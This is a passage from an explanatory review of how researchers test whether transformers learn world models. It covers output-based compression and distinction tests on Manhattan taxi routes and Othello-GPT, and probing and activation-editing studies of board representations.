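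The failures appear only in longer continuations. When Vafa and colleagues checked just one token after each prefix, the random-walk model's compression precision was 100%. In the shortest-path model, compression was worse at intersections with more two-way streets. The model may track position less reliably there, or it may spread its probability over more turns, which would bring more of those turns' probabilities close to the threshold.

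### Reconstructed maps

To see what city map would fit the models' routes, Vafa and colleagues sampled 6,400 routes from each model between random pairs of intersections and tried to fit them all onto one map. Their algorithm keeps the real intersections and adds a real street whenever a route uses one. If a route takes a turn that doesn't exist, the algorithm adds a made-up street in that direction, up to half a mile long, with its far end placed to make as many of the next turns valid as possible. The algorithm allows each intersection at most four outgoing streets.

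The map for the random-walk model has streets that run in a different direction from their label and streets that would have to pass over others. Vafa and colleagues conclude that their models have not come close to learning the real street layout. As a control, they took valid routes and changed a random turn in 20% of them, to match the share of the model's own routes that were invalid. The map built from these altered routes was much closer to the real one.

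The algorithm itself makes the results somewhat worse. It could not fit 1,987 of the random-walk model's 6,400 routes, or 31%, although only about 20% were invalid. Invented streets can use up an intersection's four places for streets, and then even a valid route through it may not fit.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, raise the more basic objection that a strange map could come from a model that has learned the wrong streets or from one that has learned the right streets but sometimes loses track of its position. They ran the random-walk model again on the same kind of random pairs. It reached the destination on 81% of rides and took a street that doesn't exist on 8.5%, so more than half of the unsuccessful rides stayed on real streets.

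The illegal turns were also concentrated in a small part of the rides. The random pairs in the test were typically 32 moves apart, while those in the training data were typically 9 apart, because a random walk seldom gets far from where it started. So the model was sometimes still far from its destination late in a test ride. States with at least 60 moves behind them and at least 20 still to go made up 0.1% of the training distribution and 5.4% of the test, but 57% of the rides that left the streets did so in these states. The control with random changes spreads its errors evenly, so it rules out occasional slips as the explanation for the strange map, but not a model that gets lost late in long rides.

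### Detours

In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues let each model choose its most probable turn at every step, but sometimes replaced that turn with a different legal one, called a detour. A random detour could be any other legal turn, while an adversarial detour was the legal turn the model ranked lowest. They only used detours that left a route to the destination within the 100-move limit.

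With a 1% chance of a random detour at each turn, the share of valid rides fell from 99% to 69% for the shortest-path model, and from 96% to 52% for the model trained on noisy shortest paths. With a 10% chance, the shares were 8% and 3%. An average shortest path in the data has about 38 turns, so a 1% chance means about a third of rides contain a detour. Since nearly a third of the shortest-path model's rides failed, a single detour was usually enough to make a ride invalid.

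The random-walk model was far more robust to detours. With a 50% chance of a random detour, 97% of its rides were valid. When the chance of a detour rose to 75%, 74% of rides were valid with random detours and 51% with adversarial ones.

The detour test needs no probability threshold because it uses only the model's top-ranked turn. But it measures more than whether the model keeps states apart, since the model must also plan a new route and stop at the right place. When Beckmann and colleagues repeated the adversarial test at 75% on 10,000 rides, the random-walk model made an illegal move on 25.6% of them and stopped at the wrong intersection on another 10.7%. They found no distinct drop in the model's internal position signal right after a forced move, but the signal was weak when many forced moves had left the model on a long, improbable ride still far from its destination.

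### Othello

Vafa and colleagues also tested the two versions of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues had trained, one on random games and one on championship games. They found prefixes by simulating 1,000 random games and looking for boards that at least two games had reached by different moves. For the distinction test, they used different boards from games of the same length.

| Training data | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
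|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-game model's result is the best evidence from these tests that a transformer trained only on next tokens can keep states apart in its predictions. It rules out the constant-output explanation, because a model that ignored the board would have a recall of 0. The boards in the compression test were openings, because random games soon diverge and rarely reach the same board later. Still, the model had to allow the same moves after both openings until the end of each sampled game.

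Testing with detours gave the same ranking. The random-game model completed at least 96% of its games without an illegal move at every detour rate up to 50%. The championship model's share fell from 100% without detours to 66% when 1% of moves were random detours, and to 5% when 10% were. All Othello games start from the same position, so if the program always played the model's top move, as it did for taxis, the 100% comes from a single game played repeatedly.

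### The effect of the threshold

The scores depend heavily on the probability threshold above which a continuation counts as allowed. If the threshold were zero, a trained network would allow every continuation after every prefix, so its compression precision would be perfect and its recall would be zero. Vafa and colleagues repeated the taxi tests with four thresholds, using smaller samples than in their main results.

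| Threshold | Random walks: compression | Random walks: recall | Shortest paths: compression | Shortest paths: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

With the threshold at one in a million, the random-walk model passes the compression test almost every time, but its recall falls to 0.11. It apparently gives most illegal turns a probability above the threshold, so they count as allowed after almost any prefix.

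Vafa and colleagues conclude from the table that every model has an incoherent world model whatever the threshold, since none does well on all the scores at once. That is true, but the size of the failure varies a great deal with the threshold. The random-walk model fails 54% of compression pairs at a threshold of 1%, but only 21% at one in 10,000, where its recall is still 0.97. So many of the pairs that fail at 1% probably do so only because the model gives some turn a probability slightly above 1% after one prefix and slightly below 1% after the other.

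They also tried two rules without a fixed probability cutoff. One allows the $k$ most probable tokens, which suits this task badly because the number of legal turns varies between intersections. The median is two, and any fixed $k$ will be too small for some intersections and too large for others. The other rule allows the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability exceeds some value $p$. With $p = 0.999$, the random-walk model scored 0.73 on compression and 1.00 on both distinction measures, which is perhaps its best result under any rule. The two models trained on shortest paths did poorly under every rule, with a recall of at most 0.34.

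### Unlikely moves and illegal moves

A probability threshold can't separate illegal moves from legal moves that are rare in the training data. A model trained on walkers that always go straight to the right-hand end of the line will give "left" almost no probability anywhere. The true boundary between positions 3 and 2 consists entirely of sequences that end in "left", so the model's recall for this pair is 0, even if it tracks the position perfectly.

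The shortest-path models have a similar problem. Turning away from the destination is usually legal, but a model that has learned to predict shortest paths should give such a turn a very low probability. The test treats that low probability as a prediction that the street doesn't exist. The championship Othello model has the same problem with legal blunders, and Balogh and Jelasity make this point about chess. The low recall of these three models therefore reflects both a failure to learn the rules and correct predictions about what drivers or players do.

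Correct prediction can also lower the compression score. In the noisy set, the first part of a route contains clues about which of the 50 versions of the street lengths produced it, and that version affects the rest of the route. An ideal predictor would therefore give different probabilities after two routes to the same intersection, and a turn's probability could be above the threshold after one route and below it after the other. This doesn't happen with random walks, because the earlier route doesn't help predict the rest once the current intersection, the destination and the number of moves so far are known. The study's paired prefixes agree on all three, so a perfect predictor of random walks would score 1.00 at any threshold.

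Other evidence suggests that the three models trained on purposeful routes and games do have real gaps. After a detour, their top choices became illegal or led to the wrong place, and confusing rare moves with illegal ones cannot make an illegal move the most probable. The championship model's top move was also sometimes illegal in the ordinary games Li and colleagues tested it on. For the taxi models, Beckmann and colleagues measured the share of intersections that a simple readout of the activations could identify with at least 90% accuracy on held-out rides. It was 99.6% for the large random-walk model, 17.1% for the noisy one and 12.7% for the shortest-path model. This is a stricter measure than the location probe's average accuracy, which was above 90% for all three.

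### Prefixes outside the training data

How a study samples its prefixes can also affect the scores. To make a pair of taxi prefixes, Vafa and colleagues picked a random intersection and destination, then took two random walks backwards from the intersection, each with the same number of steps. They did this for all three models, so the two trained on shortest paths had to continue routes that wandered around the city, which their training data never contained. They report using a prefix only if the model gave each token more than the threshold probability. This removes the most surprising turns, but a route made of many fairly unlikely turns can still be unlike anything in the training data. The championship Othello model likewise had to continue openings from random games.

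When a prefix is unlike those in the training data, the data don't determine what should come next. The low scores show that the models did not extend the rules of the world to unfamiliar histories, which matters to anyone who wants to recover a map of the city from them. The scores are much weaker evidence about whether the models distinguish states on the kinds of routes and games they learned from.

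Beckmann and colleagues argue that even the random-walk model fails the compression test for this reason. They repeated the test with the original code and got a score of 0.524. In a separate set of 146 pairs of prefixes, they read the current intersection from the model's activations at the end of each prefix. They got the correct shared intersection for both prefixes in every pair, including the 94 that failed.

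They then kept the prefixes fixed and changed only the destination, moving it farther away. They did this at each of 60 intersections, using two routes of 12 moves.

| Distance to destination (moves) | Median length of continuation | Illegal moves per 1,000 | Compression precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.983 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.11 | 0.933 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.700 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.167 |

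The same prefixes almost always pass when the destination is near and usually fail when it is far. Longer continuations give more chances to fail, but length can't be the whole explanation, because the median length barely changes between the last two rows while the rate of illegal moves rises almost eightfold and the score drops from 0.700 to 0.167. Adding the model's own activation pattern for the correct intersection after every move raised the score on the original test from 0.524 to 0.691, which suggests that part of the failure comes from losing track of the position along the way.

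Beckmann and colleagues' readout shows that the model identified the shared intersection correctly, so a failed compression test doesn't necessarily mean that the model treated it as two different places. The test compares the model's behaviour over a whole ride, and the failure may arise dozens of moves after the two routes have met. The model's predictions are still inconsistent, because it allows a continuation after one route that it excludes after the other, even though both lead to the same state. Something about the earlier route continues to affect its later predictions when it shouldn't.

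### Replications and variants

Teoh and colleagues trained new models on the random-walk data for six passes instead of one, because performance was still improving after the first. Their models have 48 layers, like the large model in the original study, but only 88 million parameters. They also limited the test to origins and destinations at most 50 moves apart. Random walks teach a model little about planning over long distances, and Manhattan's one-way streets can lead to dead ends, so on longer trips a planning failure might be mistaken for a faulty map.

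The researchers compared ordinary next-token training with three alternatives. Multi-token prediction also trains the model to predict several later tokens, each independently of the others, while joint multi-token prediction takes the tokens in between into account. Next-latent prediction trains the model so that its final vector at one position, combined with the next token, predicts its final vector at the next position. This is the second of the two conditions that make the vector a complete summary of the past.

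| Training method | Compression precision | Valid rides without detours | Valid rides with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.65 | 97.0% | 85% |
| Multi-token | 0.64 | 98.1% | 95% |
| Joint multi-token | 0.32 | 97.1% | 87% |
| Next-latent | 0.71 | 98.7% | 95% |

The main finding of the original study holds in a weaker form. All four models made a legal top prediction essentially 100% of the time on ordinary rides, but none scored close to 1.00 on compression. When Beckmann and colleagues tested models of the same shape with the original code, next-latent training scored only slightly higher than next-token training (0.556 against 0.523).

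Vafa and colleagues found that models ranked similarly on their tests and on detours, and took this as a sign that the tests measure something useful. Among these four models, the rankings don't match. Compared with next-token training, joint multi-token prediction has half the compression score but handles detours slightly better, and multi-token prediction has nearly the same compression score but handles detours much better. The compression score therefore poorly predicts how well a model handles detours, at least among models all trained on random walks.

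Training methods that encourage a model to merge histories with a common future can also make it allow illegal moves. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, show this with a linear model of five states. The training data contain only two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. With next-token training, the model learns only the steps it has seen. When it must also predict two steps ahead, it strengthens the step from A to D as well, although no such step exists, because C and D both lead to E. To counter this, Zhong and colleagues add training terms that tie each longer-range prediction to the model's own later activations, and they report more robust routes on the Manhattan data. Evaluating such a method on compression alone could miss the illegal moves, since two prefixes that allow the same illegal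 continuation still pass.

Another variant does away with token probabilities. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) compares the sets of neurons, $N_1$ and $N_2$, that are active after two prompts. For prompts that lead to the same state, its compression score is the overlap between the sets, and for prompts that lead to different states, its distinction score is one minus the overlap:

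$$\text{compression} = \frac{|N_1 \cap N_2|}{|N_1 \cup N_2|}, \qquad \text{distinction} = 1 - \frac{|N_1 \cap N_2|}{|N_1 \cup N_2|}.$$

These scores avoid confusing unlikely moves with illegal ones, but they measure distinctions in the model's internal representations rather than in its predictions. A model that stores the order of the moves alongside the board would score lower on this version of compression even if it made identical predictions after two prompts that lead to the same board.

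A simpler output test is to sample complete sequences from the model and count the illegal moves, as Beckmann and colleagues did for their 8.5% figure. This test needs no threshold and never penalizes a model for avoiding bad moves. But it can't show whether an illegal move came from merging two states or from splitting one, and a model can pass without distinguishing any states if it only makes moves that are legal in all of them, like the one that always predicts "stay" on the line. Vafa and colleagues' tests are still more informative when the training data are random and the prefixes resemble them. Researchers have also extended output tests to harder cases, using adversarially chosen move sequences in chess and seating puzzles for large general-purpose models.

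## Can a probe show that a model tells two states apart?

Output tests find only the distinctions a model makes in its predictions. Researchers train probes to look for distinctions in its activations, and much of this work uses Othello.

### Training and scoring a board probe

To train a board probe, the researcher needs the true board after every move, which a program that follows the rules supplies by replaying the games. Each residual-stream vector $h$ of 512 numbers then comes with a correct label for each of the 64 squares, and the researcher fits a separate classifier for each square. For square $s$, a linear probe computes

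$$p_s(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_s h),$$

where $W_s$ has three rows, one per label. Each row gives its label a score, which is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers, and the softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities. Fitting adjusts the weights to make the correct labels more probable. A two-layer probe adds a step in the middle:

$$p_s(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_1\, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 h)).$$

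ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This lets the probe respond to combinations of features, which a weighted sum can't do. The more rows $W_2$ has, the more complicated the combinations can be.

The usual score is the share of squares that the probe labels correctly in positions not used for fitting. Li and colleagues split individual positions at random, using 80% for fitting and 20% for testing. A test position could therefore come one move after a fitting position from the same game and have nearly the same board. Later studies used separate games for fitting and testing.

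It is easy to read which squares are occupied, because a square is occupied exactly when it is one of the four centre squares or its token has already appeared in the input. After $t$ moves, $4+t$ squares are occupied, which averages 34 of 64 over the first 59 moves, so a probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time. A probe that identified the occupied squares correctly but picked their colours at random would be wrong on only about 27% of squares. Reading the colours is the real test, because they depend on the flips.

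### Black, white or empty

Li and colleagues trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate at any of the eight layers.

| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

On the untrained network, both probes do about as well as someone who knows which squares are occupied and guesses the colours. Training the network barely helps the linear probe but cuts the two-layer probe's error rate to 1.7%. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with different random seeds, the error rates varied by about 0.1 percentage points or less. They concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

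In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell is unconvinced because the two-layer probe was trained on the true boards, whereas Othello-GPT was trained only on moves. If the activations were just a compressed list of the moves, a powerful enough nonlinear probe could decode the list and work out the board itself, even though Othello-GPT had not.

The untrained network makes Mitchell's explanation less likely. Its activations also preserve some information about the moves, but the same kind of probe could not decode the colours from them. This does not rule the explanation out, because the trained network might simply store the move list in a form that is easier to decode.

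### Mine, yours or empty

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues had trained on random games. Instead of labeling discs black or white, they labeled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy at its best layer, compared with at most about 75% with black and white.

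The two sets of labels carry the same information to anyone who knows whose turn it is, but a linear probe can't use the turn to convert one set into the other. Let $m$ be $+1$ for my disc and $-1$ for yours, and let $t$ be $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. The disc is black exactly when $m \cdot t = 1$. A linear score $am + bt + c$ would have to be positive for the two black cases, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and negative for the two white ones, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. The two black scores add up to $2c$, and so do the two white scores, so $c$ would have to be both positive and negative. A two-layer probe can combine $m$ and $t$, which would explain why it succeeded with the original labels.

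Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same effect in an eight-layer model they trained themselves. Linear probes reached at most 75.8% accuracy with the labels black and white, and 99.5% with mine and yours. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports the same pattern in chess models. A linear probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose labels that don't match how the model encodes the state.

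The linear result also answers Mitchell's objection much better. Whether a move flips a disc depends on a combination of other discs, and a weighted sum can't compute that from a plain list of moves, so the model must have already done most of the computation. Mitchell writes that she and her collaborators tried and failed to disprove the result, and that it made her rethink her position.

### How much a probe could learn from the moves alone

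A linear probe can still score well by using clues in the moves that require no knowledge of the flips. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how far such clues go. He gave classifiers a summary of the moves that included which player had placed each disc and when, but left out all flips. If $A$ is the probe's accuracy and $A_0$ is the accuracy of the best such classifier, the share of the remaining gap that the probe closes is

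$$U = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

The 1 stands for perfect accuracy, which is possible because the moves fully determine the board.

| Labels | Probe | $A$ | $A_0$ | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 0.74 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Much of the 0.80 accuracy comes from empty squares. On occupied squares, the no-flip classifier for mine and yours is right only about 65% of the time. The linear probe for black and white does worse than its no-flip classifier, so its score is no evidence that the model computes flips. The linear probe for mine and yours closes 92% of the gap. When Garg gave linear probes both the move summary and the activations, accuracy for mine and yours was 18 percentage points higher than with the summary alone, while accuracy for black and white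 did not change.

The nonlinear figure of 0.45 probably understates what the activations contain, because Garg fitted each square's probe on about 4,700 positions, fewer than in the original work. By the same formula, Li and colleagues' best error rate of 1.7% would correspond to closing about 91% of the gap. A classifier that approximated the flips with rules of thumb would raise $A_0$ and reduce all these shares.

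John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another check in 2019, the control task. The researcher keeps the activations and the type of probe, but replaces the real labels with invented ones. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{control}}.$$

If a probe learns the invented labels just as well, its score on the real ones says little about the model.

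Researchers choose invented labels based on the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copies from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations from the same position a single random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, to check whether the real probe can separate successes from failures within that position.

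For Othello, a researcher could invent a game in which each move flips a fixed, arbitrary set of squares. The moves would determine the invented board just as they determine the real one, but nothing in the training would lead Othello-GPT to encode it. If a two-layer probe read the real board with 98% accuracy and the invented one with 60%, its success on the real board would be due mostly to what the model encodes, not to what the probe learned. Mitchell's objection would stand if the probe read both boards with 98% accuracy.

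Untrained networks are a simpler control, but their results depend on how well the researcher fits the probe. Nanda and colleagues report that probes on untrained networks are only 34% to 37% accurate, while Li and colleagues report 71% to 75%. A probe that always answered "empty" would score about 47%, so the lower figures can't be the best a probe could do, and they make the trained model's advantage look too large.

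### Other models and shared structure

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) argues that probes can pick up spurious correlations and don't show how a model organizes its information as a whole. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model, including GPT-2, T5, Llama 2 and Mistral, on Othello games. When the models were trained on the full set of random games, every model's top move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time.

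Yuan and Søgaard compared the models with each other instead of fitting probes to the board. They looked for a linear map $W$ that turns one model's activations $F_1$ into another's, $F_2$, by minimizing $\lVert WF_1 - F_2 \rVert$. They then measured the cosine similarity between the mapped activations and the real ones, where 100% means that the two point in the same direction. Similarity ranged from 69% to 97% across pairs of models. Yuan and Søgaard take this as stronger evidence than the earlier probes gave that the models learned to represent the board.

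But this comparison never uses the true board. Two models that both stored only the list of moves might also match well. The models in the comparison were trained on just 20,000 games, and when those games were random, the models' top moves were illegal 27% to 38% of the time. The best match on random games, 97.2%, was between two models whose top moves were each illegal about a third of the time. Similar activations therefore don't show that either model represents the board correctly, let alone that it distinguishes two similar boards.

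The probes themselves also have a structure in common. A linear board probe has 192 directions, one for each combination of a square and a label, and nothing in its design relates them. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that has to assemble these directions from shared parts. It learns a vector $r_s$ for each square and a vector $f_c$ for each label. A linear map turns the activations into a matrix $B$, and the score for label $c$ on square $s$ is

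$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B f_c.$$

With 52 numbers per square and two per label, this probe reaches 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probe. The ordinary probe reaches only 85% when compressed to about the same size by a standard method. The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors are also its neighbours on the board, a larger share than in either of two control probes.

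If two boards differ only in who owns the disc on square $s$, this description predicts that their matrices differ by $r_s(f_{\text{mine}} - f_{\text{yours}})^{\top}$. The difference between "mine" and "yours" therefore has the same form on every square. Lee and colleagues claim only that the probe directions can be broken down in this way, not that Othello-GPT itself computes with these parts.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tests whether the model stores a second copy of the board. A linear probe after layer 5 reached 99.4% accuracy. The researchers then removed the directions that probe used from the activations and trained a new linear probe, which reached only 33%. They conclude that the representation is unique. The test shows only that the new linear probe failed, so a nonlinear copy could remain. On ordinary boards, 33% is also below the score for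 always answering "empty", so a better linear probe may exist.

### What accuracy per square hides

An accuracy of 99% per square sounds as if the probe reads nearly every board correctly. But if errors on different squares are independent, the probability that all 64 squares are right is only

$$0.99^{64} \approx 0.53.$$

If a probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, Nanda and colleagues' best result, and its errors were independent, it would get all 64 squares right on 77% of Othello boards. If the errors aren't independent, the average accuracy per square is a poor guide to how many whole boards are right. At 99% accuracy, a board has 0.64 errors on average, so the share of fully correct boards could be as low as 36%, if no board had more than one error, or as high as 99%, if all the errors fell on the same few boards.

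Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, measured both kinds of accuracy in chess. They trained networks to output the board directly instead of using probes, but the same arithmetic applies. Each chess state has 75 labels: one for each of the 64 squares and 11 for other facts, such as whose turn it is and who may still castle. The last column shows how often all 75 labels would be right if errors were independent.

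| Network and test games | Labels right | Whole state right | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 3 million parameters, human games | 95.83% | 26.69% | 4% |
| Transformer, 18 million, random games | 99.05% | 59.45% | 49% |
| Transformer, 37 million, random games | 99.33% | 72.93% | 60% |
| SLiCE (a recurrent network), 19 million, random games | 99.45% | 70.85% | 66% |

In every row, whole states are right more often than they would be if errors were independent, so errors tend to cluster in the same positions. How much they cluster varies between networks. SLiCE gets more labels right than the 37-million-parameter transformer but fewer whole states. Ranking networks by accuracy per label can therefore give a different order from ranking them by whole-state accuracy.

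For Othello-GPT, Nanda and colleagues checked whether a probe at any layer got all 64 squares right. Towards the end of the game, every probe got at least one square wrong in a growing share of positions. They leave open whether the model needs less of the board by then or has trouble computing it.

### Two boards that differ in one square

Accuracy averaged over squares is most misleading when two boards differ only in the colour of one disc. A probe can read the other 63 squares correctly on both boards but report the same colour for that disc each time. It is then right on 127 of 128 squares, an accuracy of 99.2%, without telling the two boards apart.

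Probe errors may also be most common where similar boards differ. Li and colleagues found that moderately sized nonlinear probes were most accurate on squares that had been in their current state for some time, but not too long, and less accurate just after a change. Two games with nearly the same history may differ only at a recently flipped square, which would be among those these probes classify least accurately.

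A pairwise test would measure the distinction directly. Take sequences that lead to two boards that differ only at square $s$, with my disc there on the first board and yours on the second. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the activations after the two sequences, and let $w_{s,\text{mine}}$ and $w_{s,\text{yours}}$ be the weights of a linear probe fitted on other games. The probe puts the pair in the right order if

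$$(w_{s,\text{mine}} - w_{s,\text{yours}}) \cdot (h_1 - h_2) > 0.$$

The score is the share of pairs that the probe puts in the right order, and guessing gives 50%. A stricter version would require the correct label on both boards. A probe could order a pair correctly but fail the stricter test if it labeled the disc "mine" both times but gave that label a higher score on the first board.

The researcher would also have to choose pairs of sequences that have the same length, fill the same squares and, if possible, end with the same move, so that the probe cannot use these clues to tell them apart. If several sequences lead to the same board, the difference should hold for all of them, because otherwise it might reflect the order of the moves rather than the board. The probe should not be trained on the test pairs, since a powerful classifier can find some difference between almost any two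 small sets of activations.

It would be especially useful to report separate scores for pairs of boards that allow the same next moves and pairs that allow different ones. A model could separate almost every pair with different legal moves and still confuse many pairs whose differences affect only later moves. The Othello results above are averages over squares, so they don't show whether this happens.

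### Readable but unused

Even a perfect pairwise score would show only that the difference is present in the activations. Hazineh and colleagues also trained Othello models with a single layer. A linear probe could read much of the board from these models, about as accurately as from the first layer of the eight-layer model, where its accuracy was 90.8%. But when the researchers edited the one-layer models' activations to match a different board, the predictions did not change to fit that board. In the eight-layer model, the edits worked best in the middle layers and had no apparent effect in the last two, although the probe was close to its most accurate there.

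## Do predictions depend on the state that a probe reads?

To test whether a model uses the board state that a probe reads, researchers change that state inside the model and leave the list of moves unchanged.

### Editing one square

Suppose Othello-GPT has read a game in which the disc on E6 belongs to the opponent, and a researcher wants the activations to say that it belongs to the player about to move. The researcher runs the model up to some layer and takes the residual-stream vector $x$ at the last move. A linear probe at that layer has a vector of weights for the label "E6 is mine". The researcher adds a multiple of this vector to the activation,

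$$x' = x + \alpha\, w_{\text{E6, mine}},$$

and lets the rest of the model run from $x'$. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. A separate program flips the same disc on the true board and lists the moves that would then be legal.

If there are $N$ legal moves, the researcher compares them with the model's $N$ most probable moves. The error is the number of illegal moves in the model's list plus the number of legal moves missing from it. Both lists have $N$ moves, so each illegal move takes the place of one legal move, and the error on a single board is always even.

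Li and colleagues made the first edits of this kind, using their two-layer probe. Such a probe has no single direction for a label, so they changed the activation in small steps. Each step reduced the probe's loss $\mathcal{L}$, which measures how far its reading $p(x)$ is from the edited board $B'$:

$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

Nanda and colleagues then showed that adding a linear probe's direction works as well. Each row of the table gives average errors over 1,000 test cases.

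| Study and edit | Error without the edit | Error with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, flipping a disc, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, flipping a disc, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Any mistake in the model's list gives an error of at least 2, so an average of 0.12 means that the list was perfect on at least 94% of the edited boards. The unreachable boards are the harder test because no legal game leads to them, so the model can't have learned their legal moves by associating them with particular move sequences.

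Li and colleagues also edited the squares one at a time and recorded how much each edit lowered the probability of the model's top move. In the model trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost always those that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the model trained on championship games, which makes sense if that model also predicts strategy.

### Which layers respond to an edit

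Later layers often undo an edit made at a single layer, because they attend to earlier moves in the game, whose unedited activations still carry information about the original board. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a probe read the original colour again one layer after the edit. They therefore edited the last position at layer 4, then again at each layer through layer 8. Editing only the deepest layers changed what the probe read but left the model too few layers to compute new moves from the new board.

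Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers. They suggest that later layers may still use older information or may repair an edit's damage. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) concludes from this that a world model may be readable from one layer but may take edits at several to control, because the network builds and uses the model across many layers.

Single-layer edits can work if the layer is well chosen. Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained an Othello model on 5 million random games and flipped two discs with one edit at layer 4. Baldwin then replaced the whole residual-stream vector with one computed backwards from the probe and a different game's board, which destroys anything in the vector that the probe doesn't capture. The model still separated legal from illegal moves on the new board fairly well, which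 suggests that the later layers depend mostly on the board information in that vector.

Over roughly 28,000 such replacements, the model gave the least probability to illegal moves when Baldwin edited layer 4 or 5, although the probe was most accurate at layer 6. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that edits to the last layers fail because the model has already used the board state in the middle layers to choose its moves.

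Edits can also change more than the researcher intends. When Baldwin flipped A1, which should not have affected the legal moves, the probe's reading of B2 flipped as well, and the model gave a low probability to B4. B4 was legal on the board Baldwin intended, but it was illegal on the board that the probe read after the edit. The result is therefore evidence that the state the probe reads affects predictions, though a researcher who didn't check the other squares might have counted it as evidence against this.

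High probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that an edit will work. Baldwin trained another model on games in which each player preferred moves near one corner. A probe identified the preferred corner with 99% accuracy, but edits along the probe's directions never fully removed the old preference. A probe on the model trained without such preferences reached 93%, so the 99% accuracy was probably due in large part to the board itself, where discs pile up in the preferred corner.

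### One list of moves, two boards

In ordinary Othello, a list of moves determines the board. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on games from two sets of rules, so the moves alone may not determine it. One of their variants, NoMidFlip, differs from classic Othello only in how discs flip. When a move outflanks a line of discs, only the two at the ends of the line change colour. The two games therefore agree until a player outflanks three or more discs in a line. After that, the same list of moves can lead to a different board in each game, and the list often remains legal in both for many more moves.

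An ideal predictor can't choose one board after such a list. It needs a belief state, with a probability for each game $g$ after the moves $s$. If $V(s,g)$ is the set of legal moves in game $g$, the correct probability of move $a$ is

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_g P(g \mid s)\, \frac{\mathbf{1}[a \in V(s,g)]}{|V(s,g)|},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the move is legal in that game and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose the games are equally likely and each allows ten moves, eight of which are the same. A move legal in both games should then have a probability of 10%, and a move legal in only one should have 5%.

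Chawla and colleagues fitted separate board probes for the two games and used each to edit boards in both. Edits with the other game's probe worked nearly as well as edits with the matching one. This was also true for classic Othello and DelFlank, a variant that deletes outflanked discs and has different rules for legal moves, even though the two probes' directions were only moderately similar (average cosine similarity 0.67). The models seem to store the board in much the same way for both games.

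A small additional signal separates the games. In the model trained on classic Othello and NoMidFlip, the MLP in layer 4 writes this signal mainly on the squares where the two boards differ, and one attention head in layer 5 passes it on. Chawla and colleagues tested this path on lists of moves that were still legal in both games. They measured classic Othello's share of the probability given to moves legal in exactly one game. Without an edit, the share was 0.48. Pushing the path towards classic Othello raised it to 0.68, and pushing it towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 0.01. The same edit to the next most important head in layer 5 had no effect.

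In another test, they added a direction for NoMidFlip to the residual stream at layer 5. The model's moves shifted towards those legal in NoMidFlip, but this hardly changed how accurately a probe read the NoMidFlip board in later layers, even on the squares where the boards differ. So the predictions can change while the decoded board stays almost the same. In a model like this, you can't tell which game's rules the next prediction will follow from a probe of one game's board, even if the probe is perfect.

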